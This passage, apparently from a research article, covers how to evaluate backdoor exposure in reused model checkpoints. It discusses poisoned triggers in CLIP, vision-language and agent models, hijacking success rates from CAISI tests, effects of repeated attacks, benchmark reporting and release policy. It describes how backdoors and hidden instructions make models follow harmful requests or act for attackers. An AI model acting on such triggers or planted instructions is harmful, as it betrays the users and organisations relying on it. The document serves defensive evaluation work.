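Suppose the marketplace's checkpoint did contain BadTextTower, so that b is 1. An attacker gets the trigger into 1,000 searches a month, for instance through shared links, and each misdirected search costs 10 cents. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.525 × $0.10 = $52.50. The attacker also gets it into two requests for advertising images, where a wrong choice costs $5,000. That loss is 2 × 0.752 × $5,000 = $7,520. Image choice makes up only 5% of the company's decisions but more than 99% of this expected loss. (All the figures except the exposures are invented.)

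Two backdoors with the same exposure can carry very different risks. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, one trigger is a rare string that somebody has to plant in text the model reads. The other is a kind of file path that appears in ordinary requests to set up software. The evaluation used 995 such requests, with paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents. Users can activate this backdoor without the attacker's help, so blocking suspicious outsiders would not reduce $n_i$ to zero.

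An average can also hide large differences in harm. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests on a 2024 version of the language model Claude. The attacks used instructions hidden in data, not backdoors. They succeeded 57% of the time on average across five tasks, which included sending a harmless email and stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately.

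Measured exposure may also be too low if the evaluator uses only existing attacks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for that model and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. An evaluation of a reused checkpoint should likewise include an attacker who knows how the adopter's system works.

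### When attackers can try repeatedly

For some systems a single success is enough, as when a filter lets one dangerous product through. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
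| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A public system could realistically face thousands of attacks. In a competition whose data CAISI helped analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models.

Repeated attempts are often not independent, though. When CAISI repeated each of its five tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to nearly 100%. An average of 57% can combine tasks that nearly always succeed with others that nearly always fail, and retrying adds little to either.

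A frozen CLIP classifier is a more extreme case because it normally gives the same answer for the same photograph. Suppose a patch works on 10% of photographs and never on the rest. An attacker who uploads one photograph 100 times has a 10% chance of success, but one who uploads 100 different photographs is almost certain to succeed at least once. To avoid assuming that attempts are independent, the evaluator can simulate many attackers, each with a fixed number of attempts, and count how many succeed at least once.

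### What current benchmarks and proposals ask for

*BackdoorVLM* requires some of the controls an adopter needs. For five attacker aims, it reports attack success with and without the trigger, along with scores for ordinary captions and questions. It also tests text, image and combined triggers, and uses a dash to mark combinations that an attack does not support.

One result shows why the rate without the trigger matters. After about 1% of its training examples were poisoned, LLaVA-1.5 followed 32.3% of harmful requests with the trigger patch and 26.1% without it. The original LLaVA-1.5, with no backdoor, followed 35.6%, so the 32.3% is very weak evidence that the attack worked.

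*BackdoorVLM* does not report the original model's success rate with the trigger present, so readers can't calculate the double difference. The original model is also an imperfect control because it did not receive the fine-tuning that the poisoned models did. That fine-tuning raised the caption score of the other model, Qwen2.5-VL, from 37.6 to about 138, and *BackdoorVLM* warns that changes in answer format and style can shift this score.

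Tajalli and colleagues (October 2026) studied stealthiness, or how hard a backdoor is to notice. They compared the traces that ten attacks leave in the picture, in the network's internal representations and in its weights. No attack left the smallest trace in all three. Attacks that changed the picture less tended to leave larger traces in the weights (average rank correlation −0.28).

Their reporting template includes the threat model, the share of poisoned data, clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR), followed by measurements in each of the three places. ASR is needed because a failed backdoor can look stealthy. In the small vision transformer, BppAttack left the smallest trace of any attack in the model's internal representations by one measure, but it succeeded on only 3.47% of images, so there was hardly any backdoor to find.

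Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small images, and only about 20% on ImageNet. When the researchers tested a selection of defences themselves, many that worked on small images failed on ImageNet. DIFE's CIFAR-10 results may not hold on ImageNet either.

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) covers a different setting, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Its method for evaluating attacks includes how much the attacker has to know and what resources the attack needs, which exposure tests usually leave out. One attack in its tests succeeded 7.86% of the time on one dataset and 78.37% on another.

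| Source | What it asks evaluators to report | What an adopter still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Exposure in each use, with tests that do not apply marked | Adaptations, intervals, attacker access and cost |
| *BackdoorVLM* | Success with and without the trigger, ordinary performance, several aims and trigger types | A clean twin, and reuse of the same component elsewhere |
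| Tajalli and colleagues | Attack setting, accuracy, ASR and traces in three places | Exposure in other uses |
| Abad and colleagues | Code, varied tests, running time and a defence's effect on clean models | Exposure in other uses |
| *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* | Success across datasets, attacker knowledge and attack cost | Exposure in other uses |

### Is the full matrix too expensive?

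The computation needed depends mainly on how many models the evaluator has to train. Tests on frozen weights can share most of their computation. To search 5,000 pictures with 200 queries, each with and without the trigger, the evaluator computes 5,000 image embeddings and 400 text embeddings for each model. Reranking the same pictures for the same queries needs no new embeddings.

Planting attacks, training clean twins and repeating adaptations take more computing time. Abad and colleagues needed over 170 days of it for 2,798 experiments, or about an hour and a half each. Suppose the marketplace plants two attacks with three seeds each and trains a clean twin for every poisoned model, which makes 12 models. Adapting each model in two planned ways adds 24 runs. At an hour and a half per run, all 36 would take 54 hours. This is a rough estimate, because a large CLIP model could take much longer.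 Xiang and colleagues used a machine with two RTX 4090 graphics processors but did not record running times consistently, so their work does not show how long DIFE takes.

A company that can't afford to test every use of the model can begin with those where outsiders can supply the trigger and a successful attack would cause large losses. A small first round of tests is often enough to find a strong attack. If an attack succeeds on half of 50 inputs, testing thousands more is unlikely to change the decision. The company can reserve large samples for uses where it wants to claim that exposure is low.

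### Incomplete lists and single numbers

No list of uses will be complete, because publishers can't foresee what adopters will build and adopters change their plans. But the alternative, a native score, usually covers only one use. An evaluator can account for these gaps by stating which outputs, inputs and file version the results cover, and by treating every other use as untested.

The marketplace can decide separately for each use whether to adopt the checkpoint, though a manager may still want one number for the whole decision. It could set a limit for each use, then approve the checkpoint for tagging and choose another model for search. To support a limit of 1%, it would need to test about 300 triggered inputs without a hit.

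Combining unlike measurements also makes rankings fragile. When Tajalli and colleagues left out attacks with an ASR below 80%, their combined ranking of the remaining attacks agreed only moderately with the original order (0.56, where 1 means an identical order). Agreement for the three separate rankings was between 0.76 and 0.91. Their rankings concern stealthiness, but an average of hit rates and classification scores has a similar weakness.

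If the company needs a single figure, expected loss is the most useful because it is in money and people can challenge its assumptions. However, it can seem more precise than it is. In the marketplace example, the two losses total about $7,570 a month if the backdoor is present. The expected monthly loss is therefore about $7.60 if the chance of a backdoor is 0.1%, and about $76 if it is 1%. The company has little evidence for choosing between these probabilities, so it should report the range together with the matrix.

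### What each party can do

Researchers who publish an attack are in the best position to fill in the matrix, because they have the trigger and can train a clean twin. They could add at least one test that reads an output other than the native one, report the clean model's score under the trigger, and save the result for every query. They should archive the candidate lists so that others can rebuild the test.

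Researchers disagree about whether to release poisoned models. Xiang and colleagues favour sharing code, specifications and overall results, but not ready-to-use poisoned checkpoints. Tajalli and colleagues have published their backdoored classifiers, and *BackdoorVLM* promises to release its models. Access to poisoned models makes independent tests much easier, but somebody could republish a working CLIP backdoor under an innocent-sounding name. Restricting access to evaluators would be a reasonable compromise.

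A model hub, a website that distributes checkpoints, could provide that access. It could also record which base model each file came from, publish a fingerprint of the exact file and attach test results to that version. If someone uploads a compressed or fine-tuned copy, the hub should not carry the old results over to it. These are proposals, but *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) also recommends checking where models come from.

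Only the adopter knows which inputs outsiders control and how much harm a wrong decision would do. It can often reduce the risk without changing the weights, for example by limiting how many pictures a new seller may upload or by having a person approve expensive advertisements. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to test models before using them in critical systems, filter inputs and keep monitoring for unusual behaviour. They also warn that nobody can yet be certain they have completely removed a backdoor. An adopter that finds one in a critical system should therefore replace the checkpoint if it can, and test the replacement in the same uses.
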